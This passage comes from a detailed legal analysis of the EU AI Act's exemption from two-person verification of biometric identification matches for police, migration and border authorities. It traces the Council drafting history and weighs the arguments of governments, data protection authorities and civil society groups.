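An inspector who opened the log of the burglary search would therefore find the names of the two officers, but the required entries do not include what each officer concluded, how long each looked or whether one could see the other's answer. A log can meet the minimum without showing that the verifications were separate. Providers could easily record the time of each confirmation. An inspector would then have good reason to doubt that the second check was separate if it was confirmed four seconds after the first.

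### The exemption word by word

The exemption removes only "the requirement for a separate verification by at least two natural persons". The rest of Article 14 still applies, as does Article 26. The logging duty in Article 12 also remains, although a log of who verified a match is less useful if only one person did.

The exemption applies to systems "used for the purposes of" law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, so it depends on how a system is used rather than who owns it. The Act defines law enforcement as activities against crime and threats to public security that police and similar authorities carry out, or that others carry out on their behalf. A laboratory that runs face searches for the police could therefore benefit from the exemption, but a supermarket that scans its customers for known shoplifters for its own purposes could not, even if data protection law allows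 the scans.

Authorities are excused from the two-person check only when they use a system for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum and EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. The check is therefore the default for police as well. Where no such law exists, a police force must use two reviewers even if its chief considers the second unnecessary.

Article 14(5) does not specify whether a law must mention the two-person check to disapply it, whether a ministerial decree counts, or whether a statute older than the AI Act could qualify. A statute that expressly disapplies the check for certain searches would clearly qualify. A general power to use facial recognition should not be enough, because a legislature that never thought about the check can hardly have considered it disproportionate.

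The Act also sets no criteria for "disproportionate". In EU law generally, a requirement is disproportionate if its burden goes beyond what its aim justifies, which will vary by use. At a crossing where cameras pick out wanted people among thousands of travellers an hour, a second reviewer might cause long queues. In the burglary investigation, a second reviewer might add ten minutes to a case that lasts for weeks. Under this wording, a legislature can treat these situations differently, but it is not clearly forbidden from exempting all four areas at once. A blanket exemption would be easier to challenge in court, since the government would have to defend it for the slow investigation too.

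A country that lets its police use real-time identification must notify the Commission of its rules within 30 days of adopting them. Article 14(5) does not require this for a law that lifts the two-person check, so a country could pass one without drawing much attention.

### What still binds an exempt authority

Suppose a country passes such a law and its police let one officer confirm matches alone. The provider must still have designed the system to comply with Article 14(1) to (4), so that the officer can, for example, learn how it performs on dark or blurred images and reject a match. The force must still meet the staffing duty in Article 26(2). The same duties apply when a migration agency identifies people near a border.

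The exemption still leaves a gap. The two-person check requires people to examine a match before anyone acts on it, but when the exemption applies, Article 14(5) does not require even one person to do so. Articles 14(4) and 26(2) ensure only that someone can reject the match.

Other parts of the Act partly fill this gap for police. Article 26(10) bars law enforcement authorities from making a decision with adverse legal effects for a person based solely on the output of a search of recorded images, and Article 5(3) contains a similar rule for real-time identification. The Act has no equally explicit rule for border, migration and asylum authorities that are not acting as law enforcement. Unless data protection law supplies one, losing the two-person check could matter more for a misidentified migrant than for a misidentified burglary suspect.

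The exemption may change little for providers. A company that sells the same system across the EU still needs a two-person function for the countries that have not lifted the check, so it would probably build the function once and let exempt authorities turn it off.

In urgent cases, Article 46 also allows police to start using a high-risk system before its conformity assessment, the procedure meant to establish that a system meets the Act's requirements. The force must request authorisation during or after the use and must stop if the authority refuses. Article 14 still applies in the meantime, but the force may be relying on oversight features that nobody has yet assessed.

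### How the exemption entered the law

The exemption came from the Council. The table shows it at each stage of the negotiations, alongside the deployer's duties in draft Article 29. A clause on sensitive police data in that article caused a separate problem.

| Text | Two-person check | Draft Article 29, now Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Check without an exemption | Duty to monitor and report, with no clause on police data |
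| Council draft, 23 September 2022 | Exemption for border control only | Oversight duty in paragraph 1, clause on police data in paragraph 4 |
| Council draft, 19 October 2022 | Exemption also covers law enforcement, migration and asylum | Oversight duty moves into paragraph 4 |
| General approach, 6 December 2022 | As in October | As in October |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Check without an exemption, and reviewers need competence, training and authority | Oversight duty in a paragraph of its own, with no clause on police data |
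| Leaked trilogue text, December 2023 | Council's exemption, with Parliament's requirement for reviewers | Paragraph 4 covers monitoring and reporting, with the clause on police data |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | As in December 2023 | Oversight duty in Article 26(2), clause on police data in Article 26(5) |

The Commission's proposal required two people to verify a match but did not require them to do so *separately*. The governments in the Council made the check stricter by adding that word, and they also created the exemption from the check.

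The border control exemption existed by 23 September 2022. It may be older, because the governments had been revising the oversight article since January, when the French Presidency proposed changes to Articles 8 to 15 to national officials (Council of the EU, 2022). The member state holding the Presidency chairs the Council's meetings for six months and writes its compromise drafts.

Four weeks later, the Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022) added police and migration authorities to the exemption. The Czech Presidency described this extension of the exception from the "4-eyes principle" in one sentence and gave no reason for it.

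The September wording lifted the requirement for "a separate verification", which a reader could take to mean any verification. The October draft also added "by at least two natural persons", making it clearer that the exemption concerns the number of reviewers.

Between the two drafts, Ireland objected to the check. In the Council of the EU's *IE comments on 1st part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022), it asked whether the rule would also apply to DNA, iris and fingerprint identification, where it feared a significant burden on existing systems. Ireland thought the drafters had face identification in mind but had written a rule for all biometrics.

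The October draft addressed much of this concern by restoring the word "remote" to the definition of the systems covered, partly to make clear that the definition excluded fingerprint identification systems. Routine fingerprint searches therefore did not need the wider exemption. Ireland's comment on the check did not propose an exemption for police, and the order of events does not prove that the comment prompted one.

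The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 18 November 2022 and sent it to ministers unchanged. The introduction to the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) presents the changes for police as ways to give them flexibility and keep operational data confidential, but does not mention the two-person check.

Parliament took a different position in June 2023. It kept the check without an exemption and required both reviewers to be competent, trained and in a position of authority, so the trilogue began with a disagreement over Article 14(5). Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) presents Parliament's position alongside the Commission's and the Council's.

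On 17 October 2023, the Spanish Presidency suggested a package to the other governments in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). Parliament would accept all the law enforcement exceptions the Council had introduced, apart from two. One kept police and border authorities out of the public register of high-risk systems. The other, from the Commission's proposal, concerned AI in the EU's large justice and home affairs databases. The Presidency's examples of exceptions to accept did not include the two-person exemption in Article 14(5), but the package's wording covered it.

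By December, the negotiators had settled the point. In *The Member States’ Wish List*, Henning published the text that the Council presented during the final trilogue. Article 14(5) is labelled "draft agreement" and combines the two positions, with Parliament's requirement for the reviewers in the first sentence and the Council's exemption in the second. Henning describes disputes over bans and over exceptions for security forces, but none over the two-person check. Parliament seems to have given up its position on the check without much of a public fight.

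The adopted wording is almost the same. "In cases where" became "where", which does not appear to change the meaning.

In 2026, the Digital Omnibus gave the institutions a chance to reopen the question, but it left Article 14(5) unchanged, as the European Commission's consolidated text shows. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) describes the proposal's aim as simplifying and clarifying some of the Act's provisions. Because of the postponement, a national law lifting the check would have no effect before December 2027.

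### The clause on sensitive operational data

Draft Article 29 appeared to contain a second, much larger exemption for police. In the general approach, paragraph 4 first required users to "implement human oversight" and monitor the system. It ended with the proviso that "this obligation shall not cover sensitive operational data" of users that were law enforcement authorities.

The paragraph required users to implement oversight, monitor the system, warn the provider of risks, suspend use and report serious incidents. "This obligation" could refer to reporting alone or to everything in the paragraph. On the broad reading, the paragraph would not have required a police force to implement oversight for sensitive operational data. The exemption could then have covered most of a face search in a live investigation, because an officer cannot oversee the search without looking at the footage and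 the matches.

The drafting gave this reading some support. The next subparagraph, on financial institutions, referred to "the monitoring obligation set out in the first subparagraph". A police lawyer could have argued that the drafters would have named a single duty in the police clause too, if they had meant only one.

The narrow reading is still more convincing. The clause excluded data, not authorities or systems. It makes sense to keep data out of a report to a software company, but keeping data out of supervision has no clear meaning. Paragraph 1a also required every user to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, with no exception for police.

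The order of the edits also suggests that the oversight duty ended up in the same paragraph as the data clause by accident. When the Czech Presidency added the clause in September 2022, paragraph 4 dealt only with monitoring, reporting and suspension, and the duty to implement oversight was in paragraph 1. In October the Presidency moved that duty to paragraph 4 because it thought the duty "fits better conceptually" there. Neither of its explanations suggests that it wanted to free police from oversight.

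Critics had reason to be suspicious at the time. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, asked in *Council Presidency seeks more secrecy over police use of AI technology* what counted as sensitive operational data, and whether the clause covered only the data or also the algorithms and systems that use it. Article 3(38) of the adopted Act partly answers this by defining the term as operational data about preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime whose disclosure could jeopardise the integrity of criminal proceedings. The definition covers data rather than systems and depends on the harm disclosure could do, so it fits a limit on reporting much better than a limit on oversight.

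The duty to assign oversight to suitable people is now in Article 26, paragraph 2, which has no exception for police. Paragraph 5 contains the duties to monitor, inform and suspend, followed by the clause on sensitive data. The leaked text of December 2023 had already removed human oversight from paragraph 5.

The phrase "this obligation" is still imprecise. A police force could argue that it need not monitor a system when doing so involves sensitive data. This argument has the same weakness as the broad reading of the draft, because a force can monitor its own system without disclosing anything.

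In practice, the clause mostly affects what a police force tells others. Suppose a system wrongly identifies someone in a murder inquiry because the street lighting distorted the image. The force would still have to report that the system fails under such lighting, but could leave out the person's name and the position of the camera. It could probably also withhold the image, and the provider might then be unable to reproduce the fault.

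The clause in Article 26(5) covers only deployers that are law enforcement authorities, so an asylum office cannot rely on it. Negotiators seem to have chosen this limit deliberately, because the leaked text's rule on confidential exchanges between authorities expressly protects the operational data of border control, immigration and asylum authorities as well as police.

### Whether any government asked for more

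No known record shows a government asking to exempt police or migration authorities from Articles 14 and 29 altogether. Germany is the most likely to have done so. In March 2022 it called for systems used by public authorities to be covered in either a separate law or a new chapter of the AI Act, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How the German government decided not to protect people*. It said the aim was to meet both the authorities' specific needs and the fundamental rights requirements that apply to the state.

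AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, found that reason plausible at first glance. But it also cites a report by the news service Tagesspiegel Background that around the same time Germany wanted looser requirements for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. These demands do not show what Germany wanted to happen to Articles 14 and 29, because a separate chapter could have kept human oversight, replaced it or dropped it.

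Germany's later statements do not resolve the matter. In its response to the July 2022 draft, the German government reserved the right to comment in depth on biometric identification later. It then supported the general approach but saw "some need for improvements", according to the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022). If any government asked for a complete exemption, it did not get one. The Council's drafts from September to December 2022 all applied Article 14(1) to (4) to every high-risk system.

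Governments had more success in shortening the list of high-risk uses. The general approach deleted three entries from Annex III, including crime analytics, which is software that searches large sets of data for unknown patterns or hidden relationships. The Spanish Presidency defended this deletion in October 2023, arguing that such software affects fundamental rights less than predictive policing or profiling does. The entry did not return, so police can use a crime analytics tool without any of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 unless another entry covers it, for instance because it profiles people. Where none does, police have far more freedom than Article 14(5) gives them for facial recognition.

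## The case for exempting police and migration authorities

The Czech Presidency gave no reason when it extended the exemption from the two-person check to police, migration and asylum authorities in October 2022. But two governments had objected to the check a year earlier, in comments included in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of remarks from 17 governments on the Commission's proposal.

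Spain wanted one qualified reviewer instead of two. It pointed out how often border authorities use biometric identifiers, and warned that double verification could require an "unreasonable availability of human resources" with the right training. It added that courts can always review police decisions. France called the check "burdensome" and thought two reviewers excessive because the rule would require staff and be difficult to apply. It also wanted member states to have some latitude in applying it.

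Spain and France proposed amendments that would have let every user of remote biometric identification, including private companies, rely on one reviewer instead of two. Both amendments would have kept that reviewer mandatory, and neither government asked for an exemption for police. The adopted exemption covers fewer users, but where it applies, Article 14(5) no longer requires anyone to confirm a match. The Spanish and French objections are good reasons to drop the second reviewer in some situations, but they do not support dropping the first.

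Interior ministries left less of a public record. *How the German government decided not to protect people against the risks* cites sources in the German government and parliament who attributed Germany's push for more exemptions in policing, migration, asylum and border control to the interior ministry. Its author, Spielkamp, heads AlgorithmWatch, which opposed those exemptions, and does not report the ministry's reasons. In a statement of 8 November 2022, quoted in Basic Thinking's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023), the German government insisted that EU law must not rule out retrospective biometric identification, for example when police analyse evidence. The statement defends the technology, but a government could take that position and still want two people to check each match.

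The table lists the main arguments for the exemption. Some are reconstructions, either because no government is on record as making them or because governments made them about a different rule.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Border authorities use biometric identification very often. Each second review takes a trained person's time. | The check would slow border control. | Spain, 2021 |
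| Staffing | Trained reviewers are scarce. A small unit or a night shift may have only one. | Some units cannot provide two reviewers. | Spain and France, 2021; the small unit and the night shift are reconstructions |
| Urgency | Some matches are useful only for a few minutes. A second reviewer may take longer than that. | Police should be free to act on one review. | Reconstruction |
| Secrecy | A leak can ruin an operation. Each additional person who knows about it makes a leak more likely. | As few people as possible should see a match. | Reconstruction from Swedish and French comments on other rules |
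| Existing safeguards | Courts review what police do, and police have their own data protection law. These safeguards deal with errors. | A second reviewer adds little. | Spain, 2021, on courts; the rest is a reconstruction |
| National discretion | The burden of the check differs between countries and uses. National lawmakers know their own authorities best. | National lawmakers should decide where the check is disproportionate. | Partly France, 2021 |

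### Volume and staffing

The time needed for a second review depends on the number of matches, not the number of travellers, because only matches have to be verified. If cameras at a border crossing scan 20,000 faces a day and produce 50 matches, and each comparison takes two minutes, the second reviewer has 100 minutes of work. If the cameras produce 1,000 matches, the second review takes more than 33 hours, or over four shifts, and Spain's worry looks reasonable.

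However, if most of those 1,000 matches are wrong, the first reviewer has to reject hundreds of them under time pressure and will probably let some through. A second reviewer then adds a lot of work but is also particularly useful. The argument from volume is strongest when a system produces many matches, nearly all of them correct, and a wrong match leads to little more than a short conversation between the traveller and an officer.

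Many border checks also fall outside the rule, because comparing a traveller's face with a passport photo is only verification. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), Parliament wanted to classify nearly all biometric identification as high-risk, even where people actively take part by giving their fingerprints. The Spanish Presidency suggested restoring the word "remote" to prevent this, and the adopted list contains it. If Parliament's wording had survived, Spain's argument would have been much stronger, because an officer who searched a database for a traveller's fingerprints might have needed a colleague to confirm each result.

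The Council of the EU also made the check easier to carry out. The preamble to its general approach, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), already contained the concessions now in Recital 73. An automatic log entry can be enough to record each verification, whereas France had expected officers to need a formal procedure. A unit also has to find only one reviewer besides the operator.

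Since that reviewer may work elsewhere, a rural station with a single officer on duty at night could send the two images to a regional centre that serves ten such stations. The centre would need trained staff around the clock and a secure connection to each station. That might be expensive for a small country, but the cost per match falls as more stations share the centre. Staff shortages are a good reason to give forces time to organise this, or to exempt a remote post that has no connection, but a weaker reason to exempt a national police force permanently.

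The same Council text therefore made the check lighter and allowed countries to drop it. A government that uses the exemption should be able to explain why even the lighter check is too burdensome for its authorities.

### The missing figures

The case for the exemption rests on a burden that its supporters did not publicly quantify. In their objections, Spain and France did not estimate how many matches their authorities review, how long a review takes or how many more staff they would need. The Council's explanatory note on the general approach has no such figures either.

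A police force that already uses facial recognition could estimate the burden and benefit of a second check without much difficulty. It could count its matches for a month, time a sample of reviews and record how many trained people are on each shift. It would also need to have a second person review some matches independently, to learn how often that person catches a mistake. A two-minute check that catches one error in twenty matches is far easier to defend than a half-hour check that almost never changes the result. Without such figures, a national parliament would have to guess whether the check is disproportionate.

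### Urgency

Suppose police are looking for a man who has threatened to attack a railway station. Late in the evening, a camera at the entrance flags a face. The only operator on duty compares the images and is fairly sure it is him. If the operator spends five minutes finding a colleague to check the match, the man may disappear into the crowd. People could then die in an attack, which is a much greater harm than the unpleasantness of being stopped by mistake.

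This argument is stronger because Article 14(5) covers actions as well as decisions, so the operator arguably could not even ask a patrol to follow the man at a distance. No government is on record making this argument about the two-person check, but it is probably the best one for an exemption.

A second review need not double the delay, though, because two people can look at the images at the same time. Portugal, which wanted a stricter check than the Commission had proposed, suggested in its 2021 comments that one reviewer could be "in the field" and see the person from a different perspective, to avoid having two people side by side in front of the same screen. This could also save time, since an officer already at the station could compare the man's face with the image on a phone.

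This does not help if nobody else is available. But a mistake in such a case can send armed officers after an innocent passenger, so urgency makes both mistakes and delays more harmful. Still, a sensible law would probably let the operator act alone in a real emergency.

The AI Act already contains such exceptions, including one in Article 46 for conformity assessments. The trilogue text that Henning published has a similar rule for real-time identification, which normally needs a judge's permission in advance. In urgent cases, police could start without permission if they requested it within 48 hours. If the judge refused, they had to stop and delete the results. The adopted Act shortened the deadline for the request to 24 hours.

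Lawmakers could have written the same kind of exception into Article 14(5). Under it, the operator at the station would alert the patrol at once, a second person would review the match as soon as possible, and the patrol would withdraw if that person disagreed. The actual exemption can also cover non-urgent cases, such as a burglary investigation that relies on month-old footage. National lawmakers can still limit their own exemptions to emergencies, and such a law would be the easiest to defend.

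### Operational secrecy

Police sometimes need to hide what they can do. In its 2021 comments, Sweden cited EncroChat and Sky ECC, two encrypted phone services popular with criminals, whose messages police had secretly read. Sweden wrote that it was very important not to reveal what police knew. If suspects had found out, they would have changed phones. France proposed a clause to keep the Act's transparency and compliance duties from leading to the publication of information that had to stay secret in the public interest.

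Both governments were commenting on other parts of the Act. Sweden's remark was about the instructions for use, in which a provider must describe what a system can and cannot do. The negotiators mostly dealt with secrecy by limiting what authorities have to disclose. The Spanish Presidency's note of October 2023 lists exceptions for sensitive operational data in the draft articles on the deployer's duties, the provider's monitoring of a system after its sale, and confidentiality. These exceptions address Sweden's concern much more directly than the two-person exemption does, because a colleague can compare two faces without publishing anything.

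A defender of the exemption could still point out that Sweden wanted to keep some abilities secret "even internally". For example, if a unit investigating corrupt police officers ran a suspect's photo through a face search, a second reviewer from the same force might recognise the suspect and warn him. The unit could reduce this risk by choosing a reviewer from another organisation and sending only the two images. If that still seemed too dangerous, a law could exempt such investigations specifically. Few face searches carry this risk, so secrecy does little to justify a general exemption.

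### Courts and existing law

Spain's argument about courts is most convincing when a match leads to a prosecution. The defence can then challenge the identification, and a judge can ask what other evidence there is. On this view, a second reviewer duplicates work that the courts will later do more thoroughly.

But the two-person check applies well before a case reaches court. According to Czechia's comments, the Commission was asked at a workshop on the proposal whether the "four eyes" principle would interfere with the independence of judges, and it answered that the rule concerned the initial assessment of a system's output, not courts. If police stop a man because of a wrong match and release him after twenty minutes, he may never see a judge or even learn that a match was the reason. A court could later declare the stop unlawful, but it could not undo it. Judicial control makes up for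 a missing second reviewer only in cases that reach a court, and by then the person may already have been detained overnight.

Police could also argue that they already follow their own data protection law, the Law Enforcement Directive, and that the AI Act adds a second layer of rules. Sweden made a similar point in 2021, when it complained that it was difficult to see how the proposed Act related to existing data protection law and that authorities might struggle to comply with both. It proposed adding an article to explain the relationship. This argument supports the exemption only if data protection law already requires someone to check a match before an officer acts on it.

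### National discretion

Some governments doubted that the EU should set detailed rules for police. Slovakia wanted the Council's lawyers to examine whether the treaties gave the EU enough power to adopt the proposal, since it appeared to reach into areas such as public security, where member states have their own powers. Czechia questioned the decision to write one law for all sectors and asked for a proper analysis of its effects on fields such as law enforcement.

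The two-person exemption partly reflects this view, since a national law can waive the check. A country with a long land border and few officers may face a different burden from one where nearly all travellers arrive at two large airports. A national parliament can hear from its own police, debate the matter in public and change the law if it works badly. It is also better that a legislature makes this decision than that a police chief who is short of staff does.

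The main weakness of the argument is that a wrong match does the same harm in every country. Under the exemption, a traveller who resembles a wanted person might have the match checked by two reviewers at one border but not at the next. Variation would be easier to accept if governments had to justify it to the Commission, but Article 14(5) does not require this. France had also asked for less than the exemption gives, only latitude in the *practical application* of the check. The law could have given countries that latitude by requiring two reviewers everywhere and letting each country decide how to train them and record their decisions.

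Governments have continued to guard their control over police AI. In the Digital Omnibus talks, the Council listed the systems that national authorities would still supervise where the Commission's AI Office would otherwise be responsible. The list includes law enforcement and border management systems, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*.

### Requests for more relief since 2025

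The Omnibus also gave governments an obvious opportunity to ask for a wider exemption. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects comments that 21 governments sent in February and March. Seven of them opened with general remarks, on subjects such as fixed deadlines and a proposed ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. In these remarks, none of the seven mentioned the two-person check or asked for lighter oversight of police systems.

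Police and interior officials were more concerned with the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a note from the Cypriot Presidency, reports that national delegates in the Council's police working party told the Commission in December 2025 that the guidelines had to meet the operational needs of law enforcement. It also reports that Ireland, speaking for a group of member states at a meeting of security officials in Nicosia on 9 January 2026, warned that "disproportionate or overly broad compliance requirements" could make established police systems ineffective in practice. Ireland also announced a letter from ministers.

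*EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that 23 member states supported the letter by the end of January. The letter called on the Commission to give specific consideration to police uses of AI such as biometric identification. With that much support, the concern is hard to dismiss as the view of a few hardline interior ministries. However, neither the Presidency's note nor Bertuzzi's summary gives an example of a system that the rules would make unusable.

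The guidelines could affect police far more than the two-person exemption does, because Articles 14 and 26 do not apply at all to systems that are not classed as high-risk. The Presidency had expected the guidelines by early February, but the Commission published its draft only in May. That draft still classes facial recognition on recorded footage as high-risk.

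## The case for holding these authorities to the full rules

Opponents of special treatment for police and migration authorities want the strictest rules for the bodies that can do the most harm. If a supermarket uses remote biometric identification to look for known shoplifters, assuming data protection law allows the scans at all, two people must verify a match before a guard acts on it. One reviewer may be enough when police use the same software to look for a suspect, if national law lifts the two-person check, even though police can arrest the suspect and the guard can only ask the customer to leave.

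Data protection authorities, members of the European Parliament and civil society groups have made similar arguments since 2021. Most objected to exemptions from public registration, gaps in the Act's bans, or the exclusion of national security, and few discussed the two-person check in Article 14(5). Many of their reasons also apply to the exemption from that check, but a critic of the exemption has to build the case from arguments about other rules.

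### What the data protection authorities asked for

The most direct official comments on human oversight came in *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) issued two months after the Commission's proposal. The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions. The two bodies welcomed Article 14 but wanted "highly qualified human oversight", partly to protect people's right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. They also warned that a system trained on personal data could develop biased patterns, and named qualified human oversight as a safeguard.

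Neither comment concerns the number of reviewers, and the proposal did not yet contain an exemption for the two bodies to oppose.

The proposal lifted a transparency duty for AI systems used against crime. The EDPB and EDPS considered this exception too broad, which suggests how they might have judged the oversight exemption. Because of the presumption of innocence, they wanted stronger safeguards when police try to prevent or detect crimes than when police investigate them. Where secrecy made it impossible to inform the public, they wanted other safeguards instead, including registration with the supervisory authority.

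Spain's argument about volume favours an exemption from the two-person check at a busy border crossing, where cameras scan thousands of people whom nobody suspects of anything. But if lawmakers applied the joint opinion's reasoning to the check, the presumption of innocence would be a reason to protect those travellers more than the people in a burglary search, which starts from a crime and a picture of the burglar. The joint opinion's reasoning seems stronger if a match at the crossing leads to detention, and Spain's seems stronger if it leads only to a short conversation.

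The two bodies also wanted rules for police AI to be "area-specific, precise, foreseeable and proportionate". The exemption is arguably area-specific, but it is hardly precise, because the Act does not define when a second reviewer is disproportionate.

In October 2023, after the Council had proposed its exemption, the EDPS commented on the negotiations again. The executive summary of *Opinion 44/2023 on the Proposal for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) makes six points, none of them about the two-person check. In one, the EDPS feared that some high-risk systems already in use when the Act started to apply would never come under it if nobody changed them significantly, and wanted the rules to cover them from the start. Lawmakers partly met this concern by giving public authorities until 2030 to comply.

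### The cost of a wrong match

In December 2022, AlgorithmWatch argued that standards should be particularly high in policing, migration, asylum and border control, where state action can have massive consequences for people's freedom and well-being. Writing for the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, Ceraulo and Reis (2023) warned in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin* that police use of facial recognition could wrongly deprive people of their liberty.

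The argument is that a wrong match can do more harm when police or border authorities act on it than when a shop does. Suppose a second reviewer catches one wrong match in every hundred that the first reviewer has confirmed. In a supermarket, this saves one customer from an embarrassing scene. In a police station it may save someone from a night in a cell, and at a border it may prevent the wrong person from being removed from the country. If a shop employee should spend a few minutes on the check, a police officer should spend at least as long.

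Several groups added that the state already has far more power than the people it watches. Amnesty International's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), a letter that fourteen other organisations signed, warned that police AI would make this imbalance worse and called for more regulation and oversight in these areas. According to Statewatch's *Automating Authority* (April 2025), the EDPS noted that the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools because of an imbalance of power. The EDPS thought this reason applied even more to law enforcement, and also to border control, migration and asylum.

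On this view, an exemption for police defeats the purpose of the check. The recital on the check, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exemption by the "specificities" of the areas concerned but does not list them. Police are unusual partly because they can lock people up, which is a reason to keep the second reviewer. A government that wants to lift the check therefore needs another justification, such as urgency or a shortage of staff.

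Quick action by police can also bring much larger benefits than quick action by a supermarket, so the argument does not prove that the check is always proportionate. A delay at the railway station could lead to deaths. The argument also depends on second reviewers catching mistakes that first reviewers miss.

The best reply to this case is that the exemption is narrow. The two-person check never applied to an asylum office's credibility scores or to scores that predict reoffending, so lifting it changes nothing in many of the most serious cases. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks police and migration authorities have escaped human oversight altogether, but it is less convincing as a defence of the exemption itself, since a wrong face match can still put someone in a cell. If opponents of the exemption want a second reviewer because a mistake can be severe, they should also want one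 for credibility scores.

### People who cannot easily contest a match

AlgorithmWatch also called for high standards in these fields because the people affected have fewer means to defend themselves and often already face discrimination. This is probably the opponents' best argument, because it explains why a right to complain cannot replace an advance check.

Suppose a camera system near a border wrongly identifies a man as someone under an order to leave the country, and officers detain him. To correct the mistake, he has to learn that a face match led to his detention. He may need an interpreter and a lawyer, and he has to reach a judge before his removal. A second reviewer who noticed the error would help him even if he never found out that a camera had filmed him.

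The Act gives people limited help after a decision has been made. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) acknowledges that the Act contains some remedies but criticises it for not clearly recognising the "affected person". Statewatch adds that EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation of a decision, and that the Act does not give this right to people outside the EU, such as visa applicants. The authority's duty to oversee its system appears to apply wherever the applicant lives, so an applicant abroad may have to rely entirely on how well the authority carries out that oversight.

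Defenders of the exemption can answer that the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, still protects the man's liberty and his right to an effective remedy. The copy of the Act in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, shows that it also leaves the Law Enforcement Directive unaffected. Statewatch accepts that the Charter and data protection law still apply, and that even people outside the EU should be able to use them to get some redress.

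This is true, but to use those rights the man needs the information, legal help and time that he lacks. The Charter may help him more by limiting what legislatures can do. A national law that lifts the two-person check uses an option in EU law, so the Charter probably applies, and a court could examine whether the law restricts people's rights more than necessary. An exemption for every camera in the country might fail that test. A court would be less likely to find that the Charter always requires exactly two reviewers.

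### Who decides when the rule applies

A rule does little to restrain an authority that can decide for itself when to follow it. The clearest version of this argument is in an open letter on AI and the rule of law that Amnesty International (2023) published that September. The signatories objected to changes to Article 6 that let providers decide that their own systems are not high-risk. If a provider does so, deployers' duties also disappear. The signatories called this incompatible with the rule of law, arguing that such exemptions lead to the arbitrary exercise of power.

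The objection is particularly strong when an authority builds its own tool. A migration office that judged its own software to be only preparatory would free itself from the duties in both Article 14 and Article 26.

Article 14(5) is different because only a law can exempt a police force from the two-person check. If a parliament debates and passes an exemption, someone other than the police has set the limit. But if a ministerial decree counts as such a law, the minister in charge of the police could exempt the ministry's own officers, and the objection would apply almost in full.

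Police also had some influence on the Act itself. In May 2022 the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly called for specific exemptions. According to Statewatch, an informal group of senior police officers called the European Clearing Board also lobbied national governments less publicly. An internal document that Statewatch obtained credits the group with "important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics, fingerprinting and the publication of police systems.

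The reference to fingerprinting is consistent with what happened in October 2022, when the Council restored the word "remote" partly to exclude fingerprint systems. But the document describes the group's own achievements, which the group had reason to exaggerate, and the passage does not mention the two-person check. Statewatch is not surprised that police lobby. Its more serious complaint is that the public could not see this lobbying and so could not respond to it.

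### Unequal protection

After Parliament's vote in March 2024, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which includes the European Digital Rights (EDRi) network, objected that the Act had created a separate legal framework for police, migration and national security authorities. The coalition's statement, EDRi's *A dangerous precedent*, predicts that the exemptions will harm migrants and racialised people first.

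The two-person exemption could produce this kind of inequality within a single country, because the Act's explicit rule against basing an adverse decision solely on a face search applies only to law enforcement. If national law lifted the two-person check for both police and migration authorities, a misidentified migrant could have less protection than a misidentified citizen.

The coalition overstates its case in other respects. It describes the authorities as exempt from the Act's most important safeguards, although Article 26 and most of Article 14 still apply to them. It also says biometric identification is missing from the high-risk list, but point 1(a) of Annex III covers remote biometric identification. The description of a separate framework fits the rules on registration and national security much better than the rules on human oversight.

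Protection can also vary between countries. Statewatch points out that the Commission does not have to publish the national rules on real-time identification that it receives, so travellers may be unable to find out what applies to them. Governments do not have to report their laws on the two-person check at all, so these could be even harder to find out about.

The EU could treat everyone equally either by requiring a second reviewer in all 27 countries or by abolishing the requirement in all of them. Opponents of the exemption who object to unequal protection therefore still need one of the earlier arguments to show why the common rule should require two people.

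### What the critics objected to

These groups did not campaign against the two-person exemption, though readers can easily think they did, partly because of confusion over article numbers. In the autumn of 2022, eleven organisations wrote to the Czech minister leading the Council's negotiations. Their letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections*, attacks an exemption in draft Article 29(5), which concerns registration, not the duty to implement human oversight.

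The signatories also wanted to remove the exceptions for sensitive operational data, but they did not mention border control's exemption from the two-person check, which was already in the September draft.

The word "oversight" is similarly confusing. In several of these statements it means that the public, journalists or courts can scrutinise an authority, whereas in Article 14 it means that people supervise an AI system. The table compares the contents of seven of the documents.

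| Source | Main objections | Human oversight of AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| EDPB and EDPS, June 2021 | Biometric surveillance, broad exceptions for police | Should be "highly qualified"; no exemption existed yet |
| AlgorithmWatch and ten other groups, autumn 2022 | Registration, sensitive operational data, national security | Not raised |
| AlgorithmWatch, December 2022 | Registration, weak limits on biometric identification | Not raised |
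| Ceraulo and Reis, June 2023 | Facial recognition, registration, sensitive operational data | Two-person check missing from their list of the Council's exemptions |
| Amnesty International and fourteen other groups, November 2023 | Incomplete bans, national security, secrecy | General call for more oversight of police AI |
| EDRi and coalition partners, 2024 | Separate rules for police and migration, registration | "Oversight" refers to the public register |
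| Statewatch, April 2025 | Many exemptions, especially from transparency | Two-person check missing from its summary of exemptions |

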